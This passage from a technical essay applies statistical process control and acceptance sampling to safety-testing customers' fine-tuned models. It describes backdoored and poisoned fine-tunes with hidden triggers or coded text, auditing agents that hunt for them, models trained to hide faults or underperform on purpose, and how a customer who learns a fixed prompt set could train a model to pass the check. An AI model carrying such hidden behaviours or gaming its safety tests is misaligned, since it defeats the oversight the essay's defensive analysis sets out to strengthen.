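The CUSUM also indicates when the change began and how big it is. The sum was last at zero after job 3, so the change probably started with job 4. The textbook's estimate of the new average is the reference value plus the final sum divided by the number of jobs since job 3, which gives 11.5 + 17.5/7 = 14 bad answers per job, or 2.5% of the prompts. If seven models in a row each had a true failure rate of 2.5%, all seven would pass the provider's test about 58% of the time.

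The signal concerns the series of jobs. Job 10 is no worse than its own test showed, so the provider has no reason to refuse it. The provider should look for what changed around job 4, and could give the next few models a longer test meanwhile. The customer may, for instance, have switched to a different model for writing training examples or begun to include a new kind of document. Once somebody has fixed the cause, the provider can restart the sum at *h*/2 instead of zero, so that it signals sooner if the fix didn't work. According to the textbook, this head start cuts the average time to catch a one-sigma shift from 10.4 points to 6.35, but false signals come every 430 points on average instead of every 465.

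A provider that watches only for rises would get half as many false signals as the two-sided CUSUM in the table, about one in 930 points. But because small counts are skewed towards high values, the average gap between false signals for this customer would be only about half as long. If every one of the 10,000 monthly jobs went onto some customer's chart, there would be between 10 and 25 false signals a month, a modest addition to the 100 or so false alarms from the pass mark.

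These charts need the same number of prompts from every job, but the number Wald's test uses varies. No model can pass that test in fewer than 97 prompts, so the first 97 answers from every passing model can be charted without sending more prompts. With only 97 answers, one standard deviation is about 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.6, so only larger shifts will show up. For customers with many jobs, it may be worth sending all 560 prompts even after the verdict is clear.

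### Models tuned again and again

A customer who fine-tunes an already fine-tuned model creates a chain in which each model inherits any damage from the ones before it. A late-2025 listing of *fine tuning* threads on OpenAI's forum includes several from customers who wanted to retrain a tuned model or had tried and failed, the longest with 15 replies.

In the earlier invented example, harmless jobs add an average of 0.4 points of drift each. If drift added up across jobs, a chain of ten ordinary jobs would take a model from 2% to 6% without any job coming near the limit of 1.35 points. No published experiment seems to follow long chains, so nobody knows whether drift does add up. It could level off after the first few jobs, or a later dataset could undo the damage of an earlier one.

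The pass mark would stop most such chains before they reached a 6% failure rate, since a model that fails on 4% of prompts has only a 27% chance of passing the 560-prompt test. It is much less effective on the short prompt sets written for a customer's own subject, where a chain could keep getting worse for a long time.

For a chain of jobs, the provider can plot the difference between the newest model and the original directly instead of using a CUSUM, because on a fixed set of prompts the changes from job to job add up exactly to that difference. The points are not independent, since a fault in the fourth model is probably still there in the fifth, so the run lengths in the table don't apply. A fixed limit for the whole chain is simpler. For example, the provider could require a longer test and a person's approval for any model more than two points worse than the original, however many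 jobs lie between them.

### All jobs on one parent model

A chart of every job on one parent model can reveal a cause that no customer controls, such as a change in the provider's default training settings or a bad new version of a popular public dataset. If 67 customers a day tune the same parent and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the daily average has a standard deviation of only about 0.11 points. A Shewhart chart of daily averages would then usually catch a shift of half a point on the first day.

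Like a paired test with many prompts, such a chart can pick up changes too small to matter. The method in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) therefore signals only when the evidence shows a deviation larger than a preset tolerance. Heinrichs proves that the false alarm rate stays within its limit, at least when there is a lot of data, even if successive errors are related. A provider could, for example, set the tolerance at a rise of 0.3 points across all customers.

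Averages also hide problems that affect only a few jobs. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same point about patients in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. A diagnostic model can get worse for one group of patients while its average accuracy looks steady. If two of the 67 daily jobs are in Korean and both get worse by three points, the average gets worse by only 0.09 points, which is less than its normal day-to-day variation.

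Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, suggest a partial answer. They monitor models that predict a number, such as the price of electricity, and look for changes that affect only some kinds of input. They plot the average of the few largest errors, rather than of all errors, on an EWMA chart, and can add a second chart for how widely the errors are spread. They use some of their limited checks where errors have been large and some in areas nobody has checked recently. A fine-tuning provider could likewise chart the five worst scores of each day. Five bad jobs would stand out on that chart, and the provider could then see whether they share a language, a task or a dataset.

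### Changes in the test itself

If scores rise everywhere at once, the cause may be a change in the test rather than a problem with the models. In October 2025, the customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* asked whether OpenAI had changed something, because their model had failed its safety test although an earlier one trained in the same way had passed. The reply mentioned an update to prevent a repeat, which suggests that the test was at fault. The reply also said that customers might need to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

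The customer's experiment couldn't establish this by itself, because it repeated both the training and the test, and either could have changed. Retesting the stored first model would have checked the test without repeating the training. If that model now failed too, the test or the software running the model must have changed.

A provider can make such comparisons routinely, and find the problem before its customers do:

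| What the provider repeats | What it keeps fixed | What a change points to |
|---|---|---|
| Grading a file of stored answers | The answers | The judge |
| Testing a stored reference model | The weights and the prompts | The judge, or the software that runs the model |
| Training on a reference dataset, then testing | The parent model, data, settings and seed | Any of the above, or the training software |

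The first check takes almost no compute, and its results should vary little because a judge with fixed instructions should give nearly the same verdicts every day. The provider can run it before each day's tests and run the third check perhaps once a week. If only the third check's result shifts, the training has probably changed.

The provider should use at least two reference models, one clearly acceptable and one clearly not, because customers won't complain if the test becomes too lenient. If the judge started to miss half of all bad answers, the acceptable model would only look better, but the provider could detect the fault if the unacceptable model began to pass.

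In other threads, customers try to work this out from each other's posts. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer whose evaluation had crashed saw the same failure on two different parent models. The customer recalled that in February 2026 several people had reported the same crash on unrelated harmless datasets, which suggested a fault in the service, and that it had later started working again without an official explanation. The status page showed nothing. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained of investing in a dataset "only to have the same data set blocked a month later". This complaint was about OpenAI's scan of the training file. Scanning a small collection of reference files every day would show whether the scanner had changed.

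When the provider deliberately changes a test, it should run the old and new versions on the reference models before switching. It must then shift the baseline on every chart by the difference in scores, or hundreds of customers' results will seem to get worse on the same day.

### Jobs from different customers are not one process

Fine-tuning jobs don't share a common source the way fuses from one production line do, and even one customer's jobs may differ. If a customer submits a maths dataset one week and general instructions the next, the failure rate may jump even though the customer was just as careful both times.

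The usual remedy is to chart each score as (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *x* is the score and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation for comparable jobs. Suppose maths jobs on one parent model average 10 bad answers with a standard deviation of 3, and general instruction jobs average 14 with a standard deviation of 4. A count of 16 is then two standard deviations above the mean for a maths job, but only half a standard deviation above it for a general instruction job. The first values of *μ* and *σ* can come from the benign fine-tunes used to set the drift limit ("Choosing what to measure and setting the normal range"). The adjustment applies only to the chart, and the pass mark stays the same for everyone.

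The standard deviation used to set the limit has to include real differences between harmless jobs as well as chance variation in the answers. With a 2% failure rate and 560 prompts, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 3.3 bad answers. If the actual standard deviation across harmless jobs is 5, a limit set 9.9 (three times 3.3) above the average is only about two standard deviations above it. About one harmless job in 40 would exceed that limit, instead of one in 740.

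Even a properly calculated estimate of *σ* can be far off when it is based on few jobs. The textbook's simulation of the standard procedure, which uses 25 groups of four or five measurements, gave an estimate more than 10% too low about one time in ten. A three-sigma Shewhart chart with *σ* 10% too low gives a false signal every 144 points on average, instead of every 370. Axel Gandy and Jan Terje Kvaløy widen the limits until the run length between false signals is long enough in 90% of cases. In the textbook's example, with 100 past measurements, this raises the EWMA's *L* from 2.938 to 3.384. Hardly any customer has submitted 100 jobs, so most charts for single customers will have to use a *σ* estimated from other customers' similar jobs.

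A customer's baseline also needs a new *μ* and *σ* when the customer moves to a new parent model, for instance because the provider is retiring the old one. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide warns that behaviour changes between snapshots, the dated versions of a model, as well as between model families. The sum on the old chart shouldn't carry over, since part of it may reflect a quirk of the old parent.

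Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for treating the whole deployment of language models as a process control problem, in which the main question is whether the system's behaviour has changed. The paper contains no experiments, but two of its warnings apply here. First, successive observations depend on each other. A customer who reuses most of last month's data will get a similar score again, and a CUSUM counts that repetition as new evidence. The provider can reduce the problem by merging near-identical jobs into one point. Second, after a real change, guarantees calibrated on the old behaviour no longer hold, and the provider may need to suspend and rebuild them.

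### Keeping the scores

None of this works for a provider that keeps only the verdict on each job, as Microsoft does. Its log would list all ten jobs in the example as "deployable".

A provider that has only the verdicts can still chart the share of jobs held for a whole parent model. When the true failure rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, the share of jobs held under the 560-prompt plan rises from 1% to about 7%. At 2,000 jobs a month, the number held rises from 20 to nearly 150, which is easy to notice. For a single customer with ten jobs, it rises from 0.1 to 0.7 on average, which is too small a change for the provider to learn anything from.

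Discarding the scores protects customers' privacy, but a provider can chart results without keeping the training data or the model's answers. It could keep just the number of prompts, the number of bad answers in each category, the date, and the versions of the parent model and the judge. That is perhaps twenty numbers per job, and they reveal little about the customer's business. Some customers will still object to the provider keeping a safety record on them, so it should say how long it keeps the numbers and what it uses them for.

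### Stricter tests after a failure

Factories also use a supplier's record to decide how strictly to inspect the next lot. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E, has three levels of inspection and fixed rules for moving between them:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of the last five lots, or fewer, rejected |
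| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row accepted |
| Normal to reduced | Ten lots in a row accepted, few defects in their samples, production steady, and reduced inspection considered desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One lot rejected, or production irregular |
| Tightened to no inspection | Five lots rejected under tightened inspection; the supplier must fix the cause first |

The army stopped supporting the standard in 1995, but civilian successors keep most of it.

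*Attribute Sampling Plans*, another textbook chapter, describes a simpler scheme with only two levels. An inspector moves to the tightened plan after any rejected lot and back to the normal plan after any accepted one. Let *P*N and *P*T be the chances that a lot passes under the normal and tightened plans. An accepted lot always puts the next one on normal inspection, so in the long run the share of lots accepted equals the share inspected normally. For that share to stay constant, moves in both directions must balance, which gives

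P(accept) = *P*T / (1 − *P*N + *P*T).

Suppose the illustrative provider keeps its 560 prompts but allows a customer only 15 bad answers instead of 19 after a held job. For a customer whose models always have the same true failure rate, the share that pass is:

| True failure rate | Normal, 19 allowed | Tightened, 15 allowed | Switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.0% | 90% | 98.9% |
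| 3% | 75.5% | 39% | 61% |
| 4% | 27.3% | 6% | 8% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The scheme raises the false alarm rate for customers with acceptable models only slightly, from 1.0% to 1.1%. For customers whose models fail 4% of the time, it cuts the share of models that pass by more than two-thirds, and the provider needs no extra prompts. This is a very good tradeoff, but only for customers who keep coming back. The first bad model from a previously good customer still faces the normal plan, and the Department of Defense warns that its schemes are meant for a continuing series of lots.

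Tightening penalizes an honest customer after a false alarm, because their next acceptable model has a 10% chance of being held instead of 1%. If the investigation clears the first model, the provider should remove the failure from the record.

The military standard counts only a lot's first inspection, so a supplier can't erase a rejection by resubmitting the same lot until it passes. A provider needs the same rule for a customer who reruns a failed dataset with a new seed. Rejected lots also cost the supplier money, which encourages better work. Microsoft doesn't charge for the training run when a model fails its safety evaluation. That is fair to customers whose models are failed by mistake, but it leaves customers with little to lose by trying again.

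### Trusting a good record

Reduced inspection is much harder to justify. Suppose that after ten passes in a row, the provider switches to a test of 100 prompts that allows 6 failures. If the eleventh model fails 5% of the time, it has a 77% chance of passing, compared with 4% under the normal plan. Some factory schemes go further and leave some lots from trusted suppliers uninspected. A provider that tested only one job in four from its trusted customers would let through at least three-quarters of their harmful models.

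Ten passes are also weaker evidence than they seem. A customer whose models all have a true failure rate of 2.5% would get ten passes in a row 46% of the time. This is why the military standard also takes into account the total number of defects in the ten samples. Its international successor, ISO 2859-1, uses a switching score for the same purpose. Under plans that allow two or more defects, each lot adds to the score only if it would have passed a standard one step stricter; otherwise the score resets to zero. Applying either rule requires a record of the defect counts, not only the verdicts.

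A long record of excellent scores is evidence about the next job only if that job resembles the earlier ones. The Department of Defense asks for lots made under essentially the same conditions, and for steady production before an inspector may relax inspection. A cattle breeder who has submitted ten good datasets about feed may submit an eleventh about choosing animals by sex. The breeder is just as honest as before, but the earlier scores cover only feed. Any change of task, language, parent model or training settings should therefore return a customer to normal inspection. A dishonest customer could also submit ten cheap, harmless jobs to qualify for a short test on the eleventh, or spread the work over several accounts so that no bad record builds up ("Customers who try to pass the test").

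The provider would gain little by taking these risks. Wald's test already needs about 138 prompts on average for a model that fails 1% of the time, and it shortens the test based on that model's own answers, not the customer's past. Reduced inspection with 100 prompts would save about 38 more prompts. The illustrative provider should use a customer's record to make tests stricter, but never to make them shorter than the standard test.

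## Investigating held jobs and counting false alarms

OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories and blocks it if it fails in any of them. Suppose each test wrongly fails 1% of acceptable models and the tests err independently. An acceptable model then passes all 13 with probability 0.99^13, or about 88%, so a provider with such tests would hold about 12% of its acceptable jobs. The illustrative provider would have about 1,225 false alarms a month, instead of the 100 it would have with a single test. If each takes an hour to investigate, the provider would need about eight full-time investigators instead of one.

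The real share of harmless jobs held is probably lower, because a model that is slightly worse in one category will often be slightly worse in others. If all 13 tests always gave false alarms on the same models, the provider would hold only 1% of harmless jobs. It can measure the real share by running all 13 tests on harmless fine-tunes.

### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% allowance equally among the 13 tests, so each gets 0.077%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 1%, however the tests' errors are related, but it weakens detection. With 560 prompts in each category, the provider has to raise the limit from 19 bad answers to 23, and a model that fails 5% of a category's prompts now passes that test 19% of the time instead of 4.4%. To get the miss rate back under 5%, the provider would need about 800 prompts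 per category, or about 3,000 more in total for every model. The shares don't have to be equal, so a provider could give half of the allowance to the most serious category and split the rest among the others.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the average share of held jobs that are in fact acceptable. For each of its *m* jobs, the provider calculates the probability that an acceptable model would do at least as badly, then sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th probability is at most *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the share of false alarms it will tolerate, and holds the first *k* jobs. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this procedure to pick out suspicious subsets of a document collection.

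The procedure is awkward for deployment decisions because its threshold for holding a model depends on what other customers submitted. Suppose *q* is 20% and all the illustrative provider's models fail at either 2% or 5%. If 100 of the 10,000 models fail at 5%, the procedure will typically hold models with 23 or more bad answers and miss 14% of the unacceptable ones. If only 10 do, it will typically hold models with 26 or more and miss 32%. A model with 24 bad answers could therefore be held one month and deployed the next. The provider would do better to use the sorted list to decide which held jobs to investigate first.

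A second test works better than either correction. The provider could keep the limit of 19 in every category and, when a model fails one, send it 560 new prompts from that category. It would hold the job only if the model failed again. An acceptable model has about a 0.01% chance of failing twice in the same category, which adds up to 14 false alarms a month across all 13 categories. The miss rate at 5% rises from 4.4% to 8.6%, still less than half the rate under Bonferroni's correction. The retests add only about 75 prompts per model on average, since few models need one.

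The provider has to decide in advance to allow only one retest. Even one retest makes models with failure rates between the two rates more likely to pass. A model that fails 4% of prompts passes 47% of the time with a retest, compared with 27% without one.

### False alarms that arrive together

Retesting a held job with new prompts removes only the errors caused by an unlucky draw of prompts. A faulty judge or a broken test will produce the same error again, and for every customer. Customers in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* and *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* describe crashes of OpenAI's safety evaluation that affected several of them within days.

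If false alarms were independent, a provider averaging 100 a month would rarely see fewer than 80 or more than 120. But if the judge broke for a day, all 330 or so jobs tested that day could be held. So when the daily number of held jobs jumps, the provider should retest its stored reference models before telling any customer that their model is unsafe.

### An agent as investigator

Some held jobs will still need a closer look, and an AI agent can do much of it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave a language model the customer's dataset and access to both the parent and the fine-tuned model. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that is now well out of date, with no special training. It works in turns and chooses a tool each time. It can:

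- read single training examples;
- have another model summarise the whole dataset in chunks;
- put the same question to both models and compare the answers;
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests;
- run an adapted version of that benchmark, with each request rewritten in the style of the training data;
- write and run computer code.

When it has enough evidence, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 with its reasons. The provider then holds every job that scores at or above some threshold.

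Egler and colleagues fine-tuned 13 OpenAI models and ran more than 1,400 audits, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools. Eight of the models reproduced published attacks designed to get past a scan of single examples, for instance by using hidden triggers, coded text or a little bad data mixed into much good data. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of these datasets. The adapted benchmark matters because many of the eight models also looked fairly safe on ordinary harmful requests and misbehaved only when prompted in a particular way.

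The other five models were meant to be harmless. Their training data were Alpaca, a collection of rated answers called HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

The share of audits that caught a harmful model depended on the tools and on how many false alarms the threshold allowed:

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | AUROC |
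|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Dataset and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus the adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus summaries of the dataset | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All tools, including code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |
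| Ten audits combined, with dataset and questions only | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

The auditor did best with all the tools, detecting attacks 56.2% of the time at a 1% false alarm rate and catching each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. Reading the dataset helps most, because it gives the auditor ideas for what to ask the models. An auditor that could only question the models detected attacks 1.4% of the time at the same false alarm rate.

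In the combined version, ten agents audit the job separately. Another agent then reads their reports, investigates further and gives the only score used. This raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false alarms, using the same tools. Combining audits helps because a single agent can fixate on one odd example, and its scores for the same model vary from audit to audit. But one agent with the adapted benchmark did almost as well, at 45.3%, and ten audits cost at least ten times as much as one.

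### Why the agent flagged harmless models

Some of the high scores for the five harmless models were partly justified. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The teaching examples of insecure code could help someone find ways to break into software. The auditor gave the protein model high scores because it judged that the data taught false medical information. Training on Alpaca weakens refusals, as many other experiments have found, and an auditor with better tools was more likely to detect this.

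Egler and colleagues labelled these jobs benign because nobody built them to do harm. A provider that judges the finished model might want to hold some of them anyway, so the reported false alarm rate may be too high for this purpose. But they concede that a strong auditor can get even a benign model to misbehave. The provider can check for that by sending the auditor's most damaging prompts, several times each, to the parent model and a few harmless fine-tunes of it. If those models misbehave as often as the customer's model, the customer's data isn't the cause.

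### Five models are too few for a 1% rate

With 20 audits of each of five harmless models, a 1% false alarm rate is one false alarm in 100 audits. With all the tools, detection is 56.2% if the threshold allows that one false alarm and 6.2% if it allows none. Removing only the ability to run code seems to cut detection at 1% from 56.2% to 4.2%, but makes almost no difference at 5%. Running code does help the auditor with coded text, but the gap at 1% is more likely due to a few unusually high scores for harmless models. The adapted benchmark without the later additions looks like the safer choice, since it does well at all three thresholds.

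If the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%. They aren't independent, because they cover only five harmless models, with 20 audits each. If audits of the same model have a correlation of 0.5, all 100 carry about as much information as 10 independent audits. The number of different harmless models matters most for estimating the false-alarm rate on a new customer's job. Even if the auditor had flagged none of the five, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate for other harmless jobs would be 45%.

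A detector's false-alarm rate can be much higher on one kind of data than on another. In a related field, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested software that detects malicious instructions hidden in text. One detector flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the harmless software tool outputs in two collections.

A provider can measure its false alarm rate cheaply. An audit with the basic tools took about 24 turns and several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average. Measuring a false alarm rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point requires about 1,500 audits of different harmless jobs. The audits would cost roughly $1,500, and someone would also need time to read the reports on the jobs with high scores.

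### Newer auditors

Later studies have mostly measured detection. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden faults, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and do not admit to it. An agent investigates a model and makes ten guesses about its fault. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of audits when the agent used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it had the best of 13 sets of tools. Some tools that produced good evidence did not help the agent, because it ignored them or couldn't separate the useful evidence from the noise. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden fault, so these audits give no false alarm rate.

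Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. On nine models with covertly harmful training, one of five guesses was right 57.8% of the time, and the method succeeded at least once for seven of the nine. False alarms are a serious problem, because the add-on tends to report the behaviours it was trained on even in models that lack them. In one test, 33.0% of answers from two models that deliberately underperformed reported something of the kind, but so did 15.8% of answers from models that didn't.

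*CANARY* (2026), which examines a model's internal states, reports no signal for a harmless change of persona or for training on random text. These controls are useful, but few customers' jobs resemble them. A more capable auditor than Claude Sonnet 4 would probably catch more attacks today and also find more faults in harmless models. Egler and colleagues' 56.2% and 1% are still the most useful figures for the calculations here.

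### What one alarm is worth

Suppose the illustrative provider used the agent as its only check. If a share *π* of all jobs is harmful, the agent detects a share *d* of those and the false alarm rate is *f*, then the share of held jobs that are really harmful is

*πd* / [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

With *d* at 56.2% and *f* at 1%, the result depends mostly on *π*:

| Harmful jobs among 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of held jobs that are harmful |
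|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 99 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 438 | 90 | 86% |

If 10 jobs are harmful, 19 out of 20 held jobs come from innocent customers. The evidence doesn't rule out an actual false alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, only 1% of held jobs would be harmful if there were 10 harmful jobs, and 10% if there were 100.

Nobody knows the true share, and it depends on what counts as harmful. Deliberate attacks may well be rare, but more than half of the harmless fine-tunes in Cao and colleagues' experiments clearly weakened refusals. Customers' jobs won't match that mixture of models and datasets, but if unintended damage counts, the share could easily exceed 10%. A provider that investigates its held jobs properly will learn more about *π* in a few months than it could from published work.

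### Two stages

The provider has a behavioural test as well as an agent, and can combine them in two ways. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 jobs are harmful, the test has its usual 1% and 5% error rates, and the two checks err independently:

| The provider holds a job if | False alarms | Harmful jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The test fails it | 99 | 95 |
| The agent flags it | 99 | 56 |
| Both do | 1 | 53 |
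| Either does | 197 | 98 |

Requiring both the test and the agent to flag a job cuts the false alarm rate to 1% × 1% = 0.01%, but it also cuts the detection rate to 95% × 56.2%, or about 53%. Both flags are required, in effect, if the agent sees only the jobs that failed the test and can release them. The agent would clear about 140 of the 194 held jobs, and 42 of those would be harmful, because it misses almost half of all attacks. A retest on new prompts would clear about 103, of which only 5 would be harmful.

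Assuming that the two checks are independent is also optimistic. The chance that both flag a job is the chance that it fails the test multiplied by the chance that the agent flags it once it has failed. For acceptable jobs, that second chance is likely to be far above 1%, because the same slightly weakened refusals can trigger both checks, and the agent may even use similar prompts and a similar judge. If the agent flagged half of the acceptable jobs that failed the test, 50 false alarms would remain instead of one.

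The test's 95% detection rate applies to harmful models that fail 5% of general prompts. A model that misbehaves only after a hidden trigger may do as well on those prompts as an acceptable one. It would then pass the test 99% of the time, and the agent doesn't investigate jobs that pass. If half of the 100 harmful jobs are like that, the test alone stops about 48. If the agent is equally good at detecting both kinds, stopping only the jobs that both checks flag would stop 27, and stopping those that either check flags would stop 77.

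The provider should therefore run both checks on every job and hold any job that either one flags. At about $1 each, 10,000 audits a month would cost less than 1% of the fine-tuning itself at Egler and colleagues' average price, though the adapted benchmark would add to that. The provider can reserve the more expensive ten-audit version for the roughly 300 flagged jobs.

### Three kinds of false alarm

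The next step in the investigation depends on the kind of alarm. Sometimes the alarm is measurement noise, meaning that nothing is wrong with the model and the alarm came from an unlucky draw of prompts, a mistaken judge or a broken test. A retest deals with unlucky draws. A person can catch most of the judge's mistakes in perhaps half an hour by reading the answers on which the parent and the new model differ.

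In other cases the model has changed, but not in a way that matters much. If its failure rate has gone from 1% to 2.6%, the rise exceeds the invented drift floor of 1.35 points, but the rate is still well below the 5% that the provider wants to stop. An investigator comparing two models will often find such changes. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tried two automatic methods on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both missed that assumption and instead reported that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but irrelevant. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next piece of text. This can reveal changes that the answers don't yet show, so it could help an investigator form a hypothesis, though it will presumably also find many harmless changes.

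The last kind is real damage that the customer didn't intend. By the definition used here it isn't a false alarm, because the model is unacceptable and the provider was right to hold it. It will still seem like one to the customer, who submitted only good examples. An investigator who checks only whether the customer is dishonest will release these models, and such cases are probably more common than attacks.

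### From release to refusal

| What the investigation finds | What should usually follow |
|---|---|
| The model passes a retest and nobody finds other evidence | Release |
| A real change within the provider's limits | Release, with the score kept on the customer's chart |
| Real damage in a subject that someone can name | Retraining with safety examples for that subject |
| Real damage that the intended use can't bring out | Restricted use |
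| Severe damage that retraining doesn't remove, or good evidence of intent | Refusal |

Retraining is the most useful of these for honest customers, and it works best when the added examples closely match the damage, as Bakman and colleagues' 50 good answers about personal data did. OpenAI leaves the customer to write the examples, using its published rules of behaviour as a guide. A reply in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* warns that the scan of the training file may reject these examples, because an example of a refusal has to contain a request that should be refused. A provider could avoid this by keeping its own approved examples for each category and offering to mix them in. The new model then needs the full test again, including prompts in the style of the customer's data, because general prompts can miss damage that remains after a partial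 repair.

Retraining on the same data with a new seed can also produce a better model. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points across the three seeds for the same model and dataset. In 4 of 40 combinations, training weakened refusals by 10 points or more with some seeds but not others. But each attempt is also another chance for a bad model to pass by luck. If every version truly fails 5% of prompts, there is about a 36% chance that at least one of ten attempts will pass. The provider should therefore limit the number of attempts or require more test prompts each time.

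Restricted use suits jobs where the customer doesn't need the kinds of output that could do harm. A customer who wants a classifier for violent posts may need only one of five labels in response, and a provider that runs the model can block any other output. The model then can't explain how to rob a bank, however weak its refusals have become. It can still choose the wrong label, so the restriction doesn't fix a model that has become prejudiced about the people it classifies. Providers can restrict the outputs of public chatbots much less.

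Refusing a job should require the most evidence, and a risk score isn't enough to show intent. Egler and colleagues' auditor could often explain how an attack worked and provide the prompts that exposed it. A person can rerun those prompts in a few minutes to see whether they work.

### What a held job costs the customer

Customers' public complaints give some idea of how false alarms affect them. But the complaints present only the customers' side, and most are about the scan of the training file rather than the test of the model.

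Customers often lose more time than money when a job is wrongly blocked. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer called thomas11 reports that OpenAI blocked a $500 job for harassment. The training data described a specialised programming language and, according to the customer, contained not one negative word. Several earlier jobs had also been blocked, but those had cost $5 each and the customer hadn't minded. OpenAI's support software replied that the company had never charged for the failed job, but by then the customer had spent a week trying to run another one. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its safety checks either.

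The absence of harassment in the data doesn't prove that this was a false alarm, because a model trained on harmless examples could still behave harmfully. Without the test's results, neither the customer nor anyone reading the thread can tell whether this model does.

Customers who don't know what went wrong may also damage their own data. One customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* cut a dataset from 120 examples to 15 to get it accepted, and removed lines just because they mentioned politics. An academic posting under the same title wanted to classify political discourse that included crude language. An Azure customer complained in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* that the service doesn't show which rows are the problem.

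When the harm is aggregate, no provider could identify the harmful rows, because no single row is harmful. After a failed model test, Microsoft tells customers to review their training data and resubmit the job. A customer with good data can follow that advice carefully and find nothing to change. It would be more useful for the provider to tell the customer how much worse the model got than its parent in each category, and to suggest safety examples to add.

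### Appeals, and how to count

Neither OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's description of its safety evaluation describes a way to appeal. A fair appeal would go to someone who had no part in the first decision, can see the answers behind the score, and must decide within a few working days. The customer could explain what the model is for, which the provider can't learn from the file. If the provider won't show its prompts, it can at least let the reviewer choose new ones.

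The outcomes of investigations and appeals are also the only direct evidence of how well the screening works, if the provider counts them properly. The share of held jobs that are acceptable is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable jobs that are held. Suppose nearly 10,000 acceptable jobs go through the test, and the provider holds 110 jobs, of which 100 are acceptable. Then 91% of its alarms are false, but its false alarm rate is about 1%. The provider can use the first figure to decide how cautiously to treat the next customer whose job it holds, and the second to check whether the test is working as designed.

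Counting only successful appeals would find far too few false alarms. Many customers whose jobs are wrongly held will give up, trim their data or go elsewhere, particularly when the job cost $5. The provider should fully investigate a random sample of held jobs, whether or not the customer complains, and record which of the three kinds each alarm was. It should also add a few models it knows to be harmful to the held jobs, without telling the investigators. If the investigators release those too, the false alarm count is too high, and some of the other jobs they cleared should have been held longer.

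## Customers who try to pass the test

Sampling inspection assumes that the share of bad fuses in a shipment, though unknown, is the same whichever plan the inspector uses. A hostile customer breaks this assumption by choosing the dataset with the test in mind, and can change it after each rejection. The failure rate the provider measures then depends partly on the provider's own test.

### What random prompts still guarantee

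The acceptance plan's error rates largely hold even when customers try to pass the test, because the chance in the binomial formula comes from the provider's random draw of prompts, which the customer does not influence. If a model misbehaves on 5% of a bank of 10,000 prompts, a provider that draws 560 at random will hold the model about 95% of the time, whether the customer was careless, unlucky or malicious. The provider must make the draw after training, and the customer must not be able to predict it.

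Under these conditions the provider could publish the plan. To have a 95% chance of passing, a customer who knows that the test allows up to 19 bad answers on 560 prompts would still have to lower the model's failure rate on the whole bank to about 2.4%, which is close to what the provider wanted.

A fixed set of prompts gives much less protection than random draws from a larger bank, because a customer who learned the prompts could train the model to behave well on exactly those. If a customer learned all 560 prompts from one random draw, the next draw would contain only about 31 of them, and the chance that a 5% model passes would rise from about 4% to 7 or 8%. Random draws give no protection if the whole bank is public, as a well-known benchmark is.

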